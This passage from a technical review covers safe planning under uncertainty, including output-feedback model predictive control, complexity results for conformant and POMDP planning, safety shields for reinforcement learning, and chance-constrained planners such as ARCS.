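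They compared several bounds on one simulated flight of a drone with ten states, five of which it measured. The online bound that needed the least computation did not improve on the fixed one. A set-membership bound, which keeps only the states consistent with the last four readings, was 75% smaller on average but took far more computation. It also needs the global optimum of a difficult optimisation problem, and a solver that stops short of it may understate the error. Moving-horizon estimation, which fits a trajectory to the last ten readings, gave a 40% smaller bound in about 5% of the set-membership method's computing time.

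All the bounds were still typically ten or more times the true error. Köhler and colleagues attribute this to the caution of worst-case bounds, since 15 separate disturbances are very unlikely to all take their worst values at once. The gap is smaller in terms of distance because they measure error with a quadratic function, so a factor of ten in error is roughly a factor of three in distance, and a 75% cut halves the distance. Even the best of these methods leaves much of the conservatism, because it still bounds the worst case.

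### Unknown parameters, nonlinear systems and computing time

Dey and Bhasin (2025), in *Adaptive Output Feedback MPC with Guaranteed Stability and Robustness*, consider systems in which some model parameters and part of the state are unknown. One estimator tracks both. The planner computes an inner tube that contains the estimated state, then adds the possible estimation errors to get an outer tube that contains the true state. Because the error sets shrink over time, the terminal set can be larger than in their earlier method, which used a single fixed error set, so more starting states have an acceptable plan. They prove recursive feasibility for this design too.

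Their example has four states. Preparation took 182.61 seconds, and each step then took an average of 0.927 seconds on a laptop-class processor. That would suit a slow industrial process but not a drone. The example is also fairly easy. Only four of the sixteen parameters are uncertain, the three larger ones by less than 1%, and the sensors measure two of the states without noise. More recently, *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) also updates the uncertainty sets as measurements arrive and keeps the guarantee.

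If noisy data replace the model, the real system may be unable to follow the planned trajectory. *A Unified Framework for Robust Data-Driven Model Predictive Control with Terminal Ingredients* (2026) bounds the difference between the predicted output and the output that the planned inputs would produce on the real system. It uses that bound to construct an acceptable plan for the next step.

Leeman and colleagues have much faster results for nonlinear systems, but they assume that the controller measures the whole state. Their planner chooses the trajectory, the feedback and a bound on the model's error together, and they prove recursive feasibility if the terminal set is invariant. For a rocket with 17 states, each step averaged 19.7 milliseconds, within the 50 milliseconds available. For a cart with a pole balanced on it, the specialised solver needed about a millisecond per iteration,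 while a general-purpose one took 5.4 seconds to finish a 15-step plan.

However, the rocket version left out the terminal constraints and part of the model-error bound, which made it easier to set up but relaxed some of the guarantees. The landing is good evidence for planning with margins, but it doesn't test the terminal set. The researchers did include the terminal set in a cart-pole demonstration, using a general-purpose solver that they describe as extremely slow. On a processor built for spacecraft, the main optimisation step alone took 2.8 seconds for a ten-step plan.

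### Ending every plan with a stop

The most common terminal set in practice is probably a safe stop. It is easy to describe and check, and it suits a controller with poor sensors because a stopped system's position, unlike that of most moving systems, does not become less certain without new readings. If a parked cart's position is known to within a metre, it stays known to within a metre even if every later reading is lost.

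Requiring a full stop within the horizon can slow the system's progress. If the cart's two-step plans all had to end at rest, it could never exceed speed 1 and would need 20 steps to reach the wall. With the larger terminal set, which requires only enough room to stop, it needs eight. Planning five steps ahead would also reduce the total to eight with every plan still ending at rest, but would require more computation. Köhler and colleagues impose this kind of stop on their drone, with each two-second plan ending in a hover at position 3.7, just short of a limit at 4.

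In ramp metering, which uses traffic signals to limit how many vehicles enter a freeway, stopping can mean closing the ramps. Li and Savla (2023), in *Output-feedback adaptive model predictive control for ramp metering*, designed a controller for a freeway whose speeds and capacities are uncertain and whose sensors may cover only the ramps and the entrance. For every other section, the controller tracks upper and lower bounds on the number of vehicles. Each plan must end with few vehicles on the freeway. Closing every ramp keeps that condition true because the freeway then only empties.

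Li and Savla proved that, under constant demand, their controller keeps the queues bounded whenever any controller could. In simulations with known parameters, ALINEA, a widely used metering rule, let the queues grow without limit even when every section was measured. Planners with other estimators worked only when every section was measured, while Li and Savla's worked with fewer measured sections. But with one of four sections measured and the parameters unknown, planning took an average of 209.6 seconds for a 300-step horizon and 324.6 seconds for 400 steps, too long for a signal that has to change every minute.

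The freeway is safe in the end state because the waiting vehicles are on the ramps, where the model sets no limit on queue length. Real ramps back up into the streets, and Li and Savla leave limited ramps to future work. They also describe a case in which closing the ramps cannot clear a jam, because more vehicles arrive along the freeway itself than the jammed section can release, and nobody can hold them back. This can happen because a congested section lets fewer vehicles through than a free-flowing one. In their simulations, 19.17 vehicles arrive at the entrance per step and a jammed section releases at most 18, so the method also depends on being able to hold traffic at the entrance.

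For other systems, stopping is dangerous. An aeroplane needs airspeed to stay up, and a car that stops on a railway crossing is worse off than one that keeps going. The core at Three Mile Island melted after the reactor had shut down, because nuclear fuel goes on producing heat, so a safe end state for a reactor has to include working cooling. Designers of such systems need some other manoeuvre that the system can keep up, such as a holding pattern for an aircraft. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) takes a related approach, using simulations of the system under a prescribed backup controller to derive conditions that keep the true state safe when the controller has only an estimate with a bounded error.

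The drone model that Köhler and colleagues use does not include a battery, so hovering is safe indefinitely in the model, although a real drone can hover only until its battery runs out. If the state included the remaining charge, a safe plan would have to end with enough charge to reach a landing place.

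## Finite models: planning over every possible state, 1999 to 2025

Researchers in AI planning arrived at the worst-case terminal constraint in a different way. Their models describe the world through facts that are true or false, such as whether a door is open, so the number of states is finite and a planner can represent a set of them exactly. In conformant planning, the agent observes nothing while it acts, so its plan is a fixed sequence of actions that must reach the goal from every possible starting state, however the actions' uncertain effects turn out. In contingent planning, the agent has sensors, and the plan can branch on their readings.

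In 1999, Haslum and Jonsson, in *Some Results on the Complexity of Planning with Incomplete Information*, treated a conformant plan as a path through sets of states. Let Succ(a, B) be the set of states that action a can produce from the states in B. Starting from a set B₀, each action in the plan a₁, …, a_k gives a new set, Bᵢ = Succ(aᵢ, Bᵢ₋₁), and the plan works if

B_k ⊆ G

where G is the set of goal states. This is the worst-case terminal constraint, with G as the set of acceptable end states.

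Suppose a robot without sensors is somewhere in a corridor of five squares and has to end in square 1. Each move left takes it one square over, or leaves it in place if it is already at the wall. The possible squares shrink from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to {1, 2, 3, 4} after one move and to {1} after four, so "move left four times" is a conformant plan. If a move can fail and leave the robot where it was, all five squares remain possible however often it moves, and no conformant plan exists.

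A light that the robot can see only from square 1 makes the task possible again. If each move has some fixed chance of working, the plan "move left until you see the light" succeeds with probability one, but the robot is not guaranteed to arrive within any set number of steps. Theorists call this almost-sure success. Rintanen (2004), in *Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability*, compares it to throwing a die until it shows a six. The target-set guarantees of Bertsekas and Rhodes were stronger because their controller had to arrive within N steps.

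To find a contingent plan, the planner again searches over sets of states, and it needs a way to continue from every set that could remain after a reading.

### Why the search is so expensive

A problem with n true-or-false facts has 2ⁿ states and 2^(2ⁿ) sets of states. Five facts give 32 states and about 4.3 billion sets, and ten give 1,024 states and more than 10³⁰⁸ sets. A conformant plan never has to pass through the same set twice, so if a plan exists, one exists with at most 2^(2ⁿ) steps. Haslum and Jonsson proved that deciding whether a conformant plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that an algorithm with exponential memory can decide it and that it is at least as hard as any other problem such algorithms can solve.

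Rintanen settled the remaining case by proving that contingent planning with partial observation is 2-EXP-complete (2-EXP means doubly exponential time). The results for problems with several possible starting states are below, where PSPACE means polynomial memory and EXPTIME means exponential time.

| What the agent observes | Actions with certain effects | Actions with uncertain effects |
|---|---|---|
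| The whole state | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Nothing | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Part of the state | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

Rintanen traces the increases to two causes, one of which is hidden information. A planner that knows the current state can store it in n bits, but a planner that doesn't must store the set of possible states, which can take 2ⁿ bits, with one bit per state to record whether it belongs. The memory requirement therefore rises from polynomial to exponential when the agent loses its sensors.

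The other cause is branching. If actions have uncertain effects and the agent can observe the results, the planner has to find an action that leaves a workable next action for every possible outcome, and so on to the end of the plan. Complexity theorists call this pattern alternation. With alternation, polynomial memory is enough to solve exactly the problems that can be solved in exponential time without it, and exponential memory is enough for those that take doubly exponential time. An agent that observes nothing cannot choose its actions based on outcomes, so uncertain effects do not move its problem into a higher complexity class.

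Rintanen's hardness proof shows that storing the sets in compressed form can't always work, because a few hidden facts can force a plan to keep track of exponentially many others. The proof turns a computation on an exponentially long tape into a planning problem. The whole tape is too long to include in the problem's state, so the state includes only one cell, which is selected by chance at the start, and the agent never learns which one. Each action in the plan commits the agent to a claim about the symbol in the cell that the computation is currently reading. If the claim is wrong, the plan fails when that cell is the selected one. The plan has to succeed whichever cell is selected, so it has to be right about every cell.

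Haslum and Jonsson found that polynomial memory is enough to solve a planning problem if the plan can have only polynomially many steps. It is also enough if every fact is always either known or independent of all the others. This second condition allows valves A and B to each be stuck or not, regardless of the other, but it rules out knowing that exactly one is stuck without knowing which.

### Limits that no planner can remove

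Work on POMDPs usually measures difficulty against the number of states instead of the number of facts. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009) classifies both reaching a goal with probability one and avoiding bad states with probability one as EXPTIME-complete. That is one exponential less than Rintanen's result, mainly because the input, a full list of states, is already exponentially longer. A reach-avoid specification requires the agent to reach certain states with probability one and enter certain others with probability zero. This combined problem is also EXPTIME-complete, and Junges and colleagues note that a successful policy may need memory exponential in the number of states.

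These lower bounds don't depend on any unproved assumption. No algorithm can solve every case of an EXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time, whereas many familiar problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, are hard only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. A more capable planner, human or artificial, can recognise structure that others miss and solve many cases quickly, but not all of them. The theorem doesn't identify the hard cases, and a particular building or power plant may be nothing like them.

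### Why certainty is easier than a threshold

For a goal that the agent must reach with probability one, only the support of the belief matters. Fix a policy and let p(s) be its probability of success when the true starting state is s. Its overall probability of success from belief b is

Σₛ b(s) p(s)

Each p(s) is at most 1, so this weighted average equals 1 only if p(s) = 1 for every state with positive weight. The average is then also 1 for any other belief with the same support. The same argument works for entering bad states with probability zero.

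The support of a belief is not enough to check a threshold of 0.9. If p(s) is 1 in one state and 0.5 in another, a belief of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.95, which passes, while equal beliefs give 0.75, which does not. The planner therefore has to consider infinitely many beliefs instead of a finite number of supports. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved that no algorithm can decide, for every problem, whether some plan reaches the goal with at least a given probability. Rintanen points out that this holds for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, even if the agent observes nothing. A longer plan may always do slightly better, and there is no general rule for when to stop looking.

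Approximating the best probability is also impossible in general. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can always distinguish problems in which the best probability is above 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Revealing POMDPs* that no algorithm can always tell whether an agent can get arbitrarily close to certainty, although an algorithm can always tell whether it can reach certainty exactly.

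Relaxing a worst-case constraint that a designer finds too conservative makes more plans acceptable, but the planner may therefore lose any general method for finding out whether an acceptable plan exists. This problem arises only for plans of unlimited length, because a plan with a fixed last step has finitely many possible histories, and a planner can in principle check them all against any threshold. It also applies only to reaching a goal. For staying safe, according to Fijalkow and colleagues, an algorithm can approximate the highest probability of avoiding bad states forever in every POMDP.

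Their own result extends this to reaching goals in posterior-deterministic models, where the support never grows, such as the stuck valve. The algorithm builds a tree of future beliefs and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of reaching the goal. As long as the agent stays in one part of the model, either its observations make it ever more confident about which group of states it is in, or only finitely many beliefs can occur. In both cases, the bounds eventually get as close as the user wants.

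### Models that sometimes reveal their state

Some tasks have no last step, such as a patrol in which a robot must keep returning to its charger and eventually stop entering a certain room for good. For many such objectives, even the question of whether a policy can succeed with probability one is undecidable, and the belief's support is no longer enough to answer it.

Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, give an example that amounts to an endless series of bets. The agent can wait before each bet, and each consecutive uninformative signal halves its chance of losing. It has to win infinitely many bets and lose only finitely many. It can wait for one such signal in round one, two in round two, and so on, which makes the chance of losing round n 1/2ⁿ. These chances have a finite sum, so with probability one the agent loses only finitely many bets. The support is the same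 before every bet, so a planner that works only with supports can't distinguish a bet after one signal from a bet after fifty, and it wrongly concludes that no strategy succeeds.

Belly and colleagues looked for models in which such errors cannot occur. They call a model strongly revealing if every possible move between states has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. An example is a version of the tiger problem, a standard test in which an agent has to choose between two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening usually gives a noisy hint, but occasionally gives a sound that only a tiger behind one particular door could cause. In strongly revealing models, an analysis of supports correctly answers the probability-one question for a wide class of long-run objectives, and the problem is EXPTIME-complete. Asadi and colleagues later proved that an algorithm can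 also approximate the best probability in these models in exponential time. If an agent in such a model can get arbitrarily close to certain success, it also has a strategy that succeeds with probability one.

The weakly revealing class requires only that, whatever the agent does, it learns its exact state infinitely often with probability one. This makes some long-run objectives decidable, including visiting a place infinitely often and eventually avoiding one for good, but objectives like the one in the betting example remain undecidable. The agent can also take a very long time to learn its exact state. Belly and colleagues describe a model with n + 2 states in which this cannot happen before step 2ⁿ − 1. With 22 states, that is more than a million steps, too late for a plan that has to end soon.

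The theory still gives a one-sided test for models that reveal nothing. The planner adds a small chance of revelation to every move, which can only help the agent. If no policy succeeds with probability one in the modified model, none does in the original. If some policy does, the test is inconclusive.

### Computing a winning region

A winning region is a set of supports, and from each one some policy meets the specification. It extends the invariant sets of control theory to agents that cannot see their state. If the support at the end of a plan is in the region, the agent can continue safely, whichever state it is actually in.

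The direct method of computing the region examines every support, and the number of supports soon makes that impractical. Junges and colleagues instead turn the search into a satisfiability problem, which is a list of variables with logical conditions on them, and pass it to a solver. The variables record which actions the policy may take after each observation and which states it might then reach. The main conditions are:

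- The policy has at least one action for every observation.
- If it might reach a state, it might also reach every state that its actions can lead to from there.
- It can never reach a bad state.
- Each state it might reach, apart from the goal states, has a numerical rank, and one of its actions can lead from there to a state of lower rank.

The last condition ensures that there is always a path to the goal. In a finite model, an agent that always has such a path and can't leave the reachable states will reach the goal with probability one.

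These conditions refer to individual states, so the formula remains far smaller than the list of supports. But the solver finds only memoryless policies, which choose each action from the latest observation alone. Junges and colleagues illustrate this limit with a small maze in which three passages run south from a corridor and look identical from inside. The middle one leads to the goal and the outer two lead to traps. An agent that may be in either outer passage has to go north, but when it later enters the middle passage it has to go south. A memoryless policy can't do both, because the agent sees the same walls in all three passages.

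Their algorithm gets around this by building on policies it has already found. It first finds a policy that wins from the two ends of the corridor, then adds a shortcut, an imaginary action that counts as success wherever that policy wins and as failure everywhere else. The plan "go north, then take the shortcut" now solves the problem for the outer passages. The algorithm repeats this until the solver finds nothing new.

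Junges and colleagues tested the planner on twelve grid-world problems with a limit of 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory. It finished all twelve, taking from 2 to 753 seconds, while a standard tool that worked on the supports directly finished three. The largest model had 13,021 states and about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports, and took 745 seconds. The problem has an exponential worst case, but the planner could exploit the structure of these grid worlds because simple policies cover most of what they require.

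The algorithm may stop before it has found the largest winning region. An agent that relies on the result is still safe, but may reject plans that would have worked. Junges and colleagues report that the algorithm did find the largest regions in these tests. The share of supports that are winning varies greatly between problems. Nearly all were winning in the model with 13,021 states, but only about one in 760 was in a maze of hidden traps with a similar number of supports.

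### From winning regions to shields

A shield uses the winning region to filter an agent's actions. It tracks the support and permits an action only if every support that could follow lies in the region. The agent chooses freely among the permitted actions. Shields suit reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and would otherwise have to try dangerous actions to learn that they are dangerous.

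If the specification only lists states to avoid, a badly chosen region can leave the agent where the shield blocks every action. Junges and colleagues rule this out by requiring that every support in the region have a path to the goal that stays inside the region. The shield still cannot make the agent go to the goal. An agent that keeps trying every permitted action will reach it with probability one, but there is no limit on how many steps that takes.

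Because only supports matter, the shield requires the set of possible transitions but not the model's probabilities. Carr and colleagues proved two theorems about how accurate that set has to be.

- **Reach-avoid shields.** A shield computed on a model is valid for the real system if the two have exactly the same possible transitions.
- **Avoid-only shields.** It is enough for the model to be an over-approximation, which means that it includes every transition the real system can make and perhaps others.

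(The sentence before the second theorem in the paper has the inclusion backwards, but the formal definition is correct.)

Extra transitions are harmless when the agent only has to avoid bad states. Like Schweppe's ellipsoids, the support the shield tracks may be too large, but it always contains the true state. A rover whose model includes a sideways slip that never happens will stay further from a cliff than it needs to.

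An extra transition in the model can, however, defeat a plan to reach a goal. Suppose that in the model a jammed door can open when the robot pushes it, but in reality it never does. The shield lets the robot enter the corridor in front of the door, where it stays safe but pushes forever without reaching the goal. A missing transition is worse, because the real system can then move to a state that the shield has ruled out, and the guarantees of safety and of reaching the goal both fail.

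Both theorems also assume that the model has the right observations for each state. The welded contact switch from the valve example would break this assumption. For a real machine, the over-approximation condition is usually easier to defend, since an engineer can add every failure they can think of. But each addition makes the shield more conservative, and it is hard to be sure that the list of failures is complete.

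### Learning with and without a shield

Carr and colleagues tested shields on six grid worlds, with models of 37 to 5,976 states. Computing a shield took 2 to 167 seconds. They compared agents with a shield, agents with only a state estimator, which gives the current support, and agents with neither. The counts below are for REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, over 5,000 training episodes, averaged across the six worlds. An episode can contain at most one safety violation.

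| Set-up | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the theorem because the shield's model had the right transitions, so they are more a check on the software than a test of the idea. The other rows are more informative. Without a shield, the agent broke the safety rules in 63% of training episodes and kept breaking them after training. An agent whose shield was gradually removed learned most of the safe behaviour but not all of it, so its safety was no longer guaranteed.

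The paper gives no separate violation count for agents that had only a state estimator, but it reports that they still made unsafe choices. In one run, a learning agent knew which squares it might be in and moved south because that was best for most of them. It was actually in one of the others and hit an obstacle. Carr and colleagues also gave an agent the shield's list of permitted actions without enforcing it. That agent did much worse than a shielded agent that saw only the raw observations.

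Shields also made learning faster, mostly because episodes no longer ended in early crashes. In the maze of hidden traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps on average without a shield, but with one it reached the goal after about 47. The estimator helped too, though less. Agents with both did well, while a shielded agent that had to work out its possible positions from raw observations needed roughly 2,000 episodes in that maze.

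The shield helped little in a world where the agent has to slip past a faster robot. It mostly blocked moves with a very low chance of collision, so unshielded agents seldom collided when they made them. An agent moving at random reached the exit only 8% of the time with the shield, compared with about 1% without it. In a refuelling task with very short episodes, the shield reduced performance. Unshielded agents often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, whereas the shield sent agents back to refuel until time ran out. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how bad an empty tank is, which the worst-case rule cannot take into account.

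### Building a shield in pieces

To reduce the computation needed to produce shields for larger models, Carr and colleagues in 2025 divided the model into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each part includes the states just across its border, where its calculation stops. The method computes a shield for each part and tracks which of that part's states are possible. The agent may take an action only if every partial shield permits it. In reach-avoid tasks, if a part has no goal state, its local goal is the crossing into a neighbouring part on the way to the goal.

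They proved that the combined shield never permits an action that leads to a bad state, but not that it always permits some action. If the agent may be on either side of a border, one partial shield might permit only a move left and the other only a move right, so the combined shield would permit no action. This may be a nuisance for a robot that can stand still, but a moving vehicle doesn't have that option.

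The method reduced computation time substantially, from 598 seconds to 55 for a maze with 101 states and from 1,510 seconds to 213 for a pursuit problem with 10,368 states. It also solved a problem with 49,235 states in 4,601 seconds, while the single-shield method could not solve it in 100,000 seconds.

The state counts that Carr and colleagues list show about a fivefold increase in the size of the environment, from 10,368 states in the largest model that the single-shield method solved to 49,235, though they describe the improvement as two orders of magnitude. They also solved a pursuit problem on a 16-by-16 grid, which was too large for them to list a state count. A state in this problem consists mainly of two positions on the grid, so the number of states should grow at most with the fourth power of the grid's width. Scaling up from their 10-by-10 version gives at most about 107,000 states,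 about ten times the single-shield method's largest model.

Agents with the combined shield had no violations during or after learning. During learning, they succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield and 25% for agents with no shield. After learning, both kinds of shielded agent succeeded in 95% of runs and unshielded agents in 40%. The violation counts for unshielded agents probably come from the earlier experiments, because they are identical to those in the 2022 paper even though the new study used only four of the six worlds. Carr and colleagues chose all the divisions by hand, using the symmetry of the grids, and left automatic methods to future work.

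## Chance constraints and where the risk limit applies, 2010s to 2025

In a grid world, a few readings may prove that a robot is not on a dangerous square. Such a proof is impossible in many models of real sensors and motors because they use Gaussian noise, which gives some probability to errors of any size. Suppose a robot's distance sensor has a standard error of 10 centimetres and reads 1 metre from a wall. The chance that the robot is touching the wall is less than one in 10²², but it is not zero. The belief support still includes contact with the wall after this reading and every later one, so every plan fails the worst-case test.

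If the uncertainty has no bound, a planner cannot guarantee that a robot stays out of the collision zone, but it can limit the probability of a collision. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) uses chance constraints for this reason. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) adds that such limits are easy for users to set, since industries such as aviation and finance often state their requirements as a target probability of failure.

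A limit on the probability of failure must also specify when it applies. A plan that is safe in every possible state at the start stays safe whatever the agent observes, because observations only rule states out. The probability of failure, however, can rise after an observation. A 5% limit might therefore mean 5% as judged before the start, or at most 5% whatever the agent observes, and the two permit very different plans.

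### Limits on cost and limits on probability

In a constrained POMDP, the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected total cost within a limit c:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ c

Here C(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later costs count for less. In a chance-constrained POMDP, the designer lists the combinations of state and action that count as failures, and limits the probability that any of them occurs during the run:

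Pr(failure at any step) ≤ δ

A limit on expected cost treats a 50% chance of a cost of 10 the same as a 5% chance of a cost of 100, because both have an expected cost of 5. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) points out that such a limit therefore does not strictly bound the probability of a violation, and neither does a large penalty for violations. A limit on expected cost is equivalent to a limit on the probability of failure if a failure costs 1, can happen only once and is not discounted.

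Discounting can greatly weaken a constraint on the end of a plan. With γ = 0.95, a failure that costs 1 and is certain to happen at step 60 has an expected discounted cost of 0.046, so the plan satisfies a limit of 0.05 even though it always fails. A designer who cares about how a plan ends should therefore leave the safety cost undiscounted, even if the reward is discounted.

### A limit judged only at the start

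Suppose the valve from the earlier examples is stuck with probability 5%, and its contact switch is now perfect, making contact whenever the valve is closed and never when it is stuck. The agent can still prevent a leak by shutting the second valve, but this interrupts something useful. The plan "check the switch, then leave the second valve open whatever it shows" fails in 5% of runs, so it satisfies a 5% limit judged at the start. But in those runs the switch shows no contact, so the agent knows for certain that cooling water will escape unless it shuts the second valve, and the plan still leaves that valve open.

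The limit permits this because it applies to an average over observations:

Pr(failure) = Σₒ Pr(o) · Pr(failure | o) ≤ δ

After an observation that has probability p, the risk can be as high as δ/p. A 5% limit allows a 50% risk after an observation that occurs in one run in ten, and certain failure after one that occurs in one run in twenty. A planner that maximises reward may take these larger risks to increase it. If shutting the second valve reduces the reward at all, the plan that never shuts it has a higher reward and still meets the limit.

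*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a rover that must pass through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers a higher reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certain to be clear. The expected cost must not exceed 5, and the rover's sensor identifies the terrain correctly 80% of the time.

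If the sensor reports rocks in tunnel A, the probability of rocks rises to 0.8 and the expected cost of entering rises to 8. The optimal policy still enters, because the limit of 5 applies to the average over both possible reports. The sensor reports clear ground half the time, and entering then has an expected cost of 2, so the average is exactly 5. Since each damaging trip costs 10, this is equivalent to a 50% limit on the probability of damage, yet the policy sends the rover in after a report of rocks, when that probability is 80%.

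Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". They stress that it comes from how the problem is posed, so a better algorithm will not remove it. The best policy for a constrained POMDP may have to choose at random between a plan that breaks the limit and one that stays within it. In a larger version of the tunnel problem, a standard planner entered tunnel A 51% of the time after seeing that it was rocky.

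Replanning after each observation does not solve the problem. A rover that replans after seeing the rocks applies the limit of 5 to its new belief and turns to tunnel B, but its original plan was optimal only if it would enter tunnel A whatever it saw. In a simplified version of the problem, that plan has a predicted reward of 12, while choosing tunnel B from the start gives 10. In simulation, the rover that started on the first plan and then replanned earned 6.12. It would have done better if its first plan had accounted for applying the limit again later.

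Predictive controllers with a suitable terminal set are recursively feasible, so they avoid this problem. Checking the risk limit only at the start removes that property, because the rest of the plan may violate the limit as soon as an unfavorable observation arrives.

### A limit at every belief

Ho and colleagues' remedy is to impose the limit after every history of actions and observations that the policy could produce. At each such point, the expected cost already charged plus the expected cost still to come must be at most c. The agent can keep track of this with a running allowance d:

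d₀ = c, dₜ₊₁ = (dₜ − C(bₜ, aₜ)) / γ

C(bₜ, aₜ) is the expected cost of the action under the current belief, and the expected future cost must never exceed the allowance. In the tunnel example, with γ = 1, the rover has an allowance of 5. It may enter tunnel A after a report of clear ground, when the expected cost is 2, but must take tunnel B after a report of rocks, when the expected cost of tunnel A is 8.

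They proved that if any policy satisfies these constraints, there is an optimal policy that does not randomise. The rest of an optimal plan is also optimal from whatever situation the agent has reached, provided the situation includes both the belief and the remaining allowance. Planners can therefore use dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions of smaller problems.

The rover can still damage its wheels, because it is allowed to enter tunnel A after a report of clear ground, when the tunnel is still rocky 20% of the time. Ho and colleagues intend this, because they consider a worst-case constraint too conservative for agents that are always somewhat uncertain. One weakness is that the method subtracts the cost the agent expected when it acted, even if the actual cost is higher. If the rover enters with a belief of 0.2 that the tunnel is rocky and then finds rocks,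 it has incurred a cost of 10, but its allowance has fallen by only 2, leaving 3 for later actions.

Their planner, ARCS, searches a tree of possible histories and discards branches that cannot stay within the allowance. They compared it with CGCP, a planner by Walraven and Spaan that applies the limit only at the start, and with a version of CGCP that replans at every step. The test problems are the simplified and larger tunnel problems, a version of the tiger problem, and three sizes of RockSample, in which a rover decides which rocks on a grid are worth sampling. Each cell below shows the share of runs in which the allowance fell below zero, followed by the average reward.

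| Problem | Limit at the start | Limit at the start, replanned | Limit at every belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 51%, 12.00 | 0%, 6.12 | 0%, 10.00 |
| Tiger | 75%, −1.69 | 14%, −2.98 | 0%, −5.75 |
| RockSample, small | 51%, 10.43 | 78%, 1.68 | 0%, 6.52 |
| RockSample, medium | 41%, 11.98 | 18%, 9.64 | 0%, 11.77 |
| RockSample, large | 36%, 10.78 | 20%, 11.17 | 0%, 6.61 |
| Larger tunnels | 50%, 1.61 | 31%, 1.22 | 0%, 1.03 |

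CGCP was not designed to satisfy the stricter constraint, so its violations show how much the two constraints differ, not that the planner is faulty. The difference is large even in the tiger and RockSample problems, which other researchers designed. Replanning removed the violations only in the simplified tunnels, and it increased them in the small RockSample problem.

Under its stricter limit, ARCS earned about 2% less reward than CGCP on the medium RockSample problem and nearly 40% less on the large one. Some of that loss probably comes from ARCS's slower search. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it no longer mattered, ARCS still reached a reward of only 15.3 on the medium problem after 1,000 seconds, against 24.0 for CGCP. ARCS is slower because it has to treat the same belief with two different allowances as separate cases. If it finishes, its policy is guaranteed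 to satisfy the constraints and to be close to optimal, but on some problems it may never finish.

Planners with chance constraints face the same choice of where to apply the limit. According to *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023), earlier work on collision avoidance averaged the risk over all future observations. RAO*, a 2016 planner by Santana, Thiébaux and Williams, partly fixed this by enforcing the limit from each belief in the plan except the final ones. Zhitnikov and Indelman's formulation limits both how much risk a belief may contain and how often the agent may end up on a path with a belief that exceeds that amount. For example, an engineer could require that in 99% of runs no belief has a risk above 5%.

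### Safe-reachability and the cup

Wang and colleagues require that, for every possible sequence of observations, the plan reaches one of the goal beliefs described earlier within a fixed number of steps and passes only through safe beliefs. The limit on steps keeps the problem solvable, since it is undecidable without one.

In their kitchen example, a robot in front of a storage area can pick up a cup with either hand. Each hand hits the storage area 10% of the time. The left hand ends up holding the cup 90% of the time and the right hand 85%. As before, the probability of holding the cup must be above 0.8 and the probability of a collision must be below 0.2.

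If the designer assigns a reward R for the cup and a penalty P for a collision, the left hand has an expected value of 0.9R − 0.1P and the right hand 0.85R − 0.1P. The left hand is better for any positive reward, however large the penalty. It is also better under a chance constraint judged at the start, because both hands have the same acceptable 10% risk of collision and the left is more likely to get the cup.

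After trying to pick up the cup, the robot gets a reading of whether the cup is in its hand. If it used the left hand and the reading is "no cup", the probability of a collision rises to 0.28 and the probability of holding the cup falls to 0.72. Both figures violate their limits. A shift this large requires the reading to be 3.5 times as likely after a collision as after a success. Only the right hand meets the requirement on every branch, so the planner chooses it.

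The example does not quite support Wang and colleagues' claim that this better guarantees both safety and success. By their figures, the right hand collides as often as the left and gets the cup less often. If the robot had no sensor to check its left hand, its belief would stay at 0.1 and 0.9 and the left hand would meet the constraint, so adding the sensor rules out an action that would otherwise be acceptable.

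In the valve example, the agent can still shut the second valve after a bad reading, and a limit at every belief forces it to. In the kitchen, any collision has already happened by the time the reading arrives. A limit at every belief clearly reduces harm when the agent can still act on what it has observed. Otherwise, it mainly ensures that the agent finishes with a certain level of confidence, which may be useful if somebody relies on the robot's final report but doesn't reduce the number of collisions.

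Like Junges and colleagues, Wang and colleagues search for plans with a solver, but their conditions include the probabilities in each belief. Their method works as follows:

- The solver finds one sequence of actions and observations that passes through safe beliefs to a goal belief.
- Working back from the last step, the method considers every other observation that could have occurred, and looks for a plan that succeeds from there.
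- If it can't find one, it rules out every sequence with the same beginning and asks the solver for another.
- When no candidates are left, it allows one more step and tries again, up to the maximum.

They tested this on a simulated kitchen with 24 cells, ten robot actions, a varying number of obstacles in unknown positions and a limit of 20 steps. They estimate that there were at least 10²¹ possible plans, and in the largest test the method checked only about 120. The method handles many actions well, but computing time still grew exponentially with the number of obstacles because the finished policy must include a response to every sequence of observations.

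### How small risks add up

A risk limit at each step can still allow a high total risk. If a robot has an independent 1% chance of a collision at each of 100 steps, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Risk at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | more than 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
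| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

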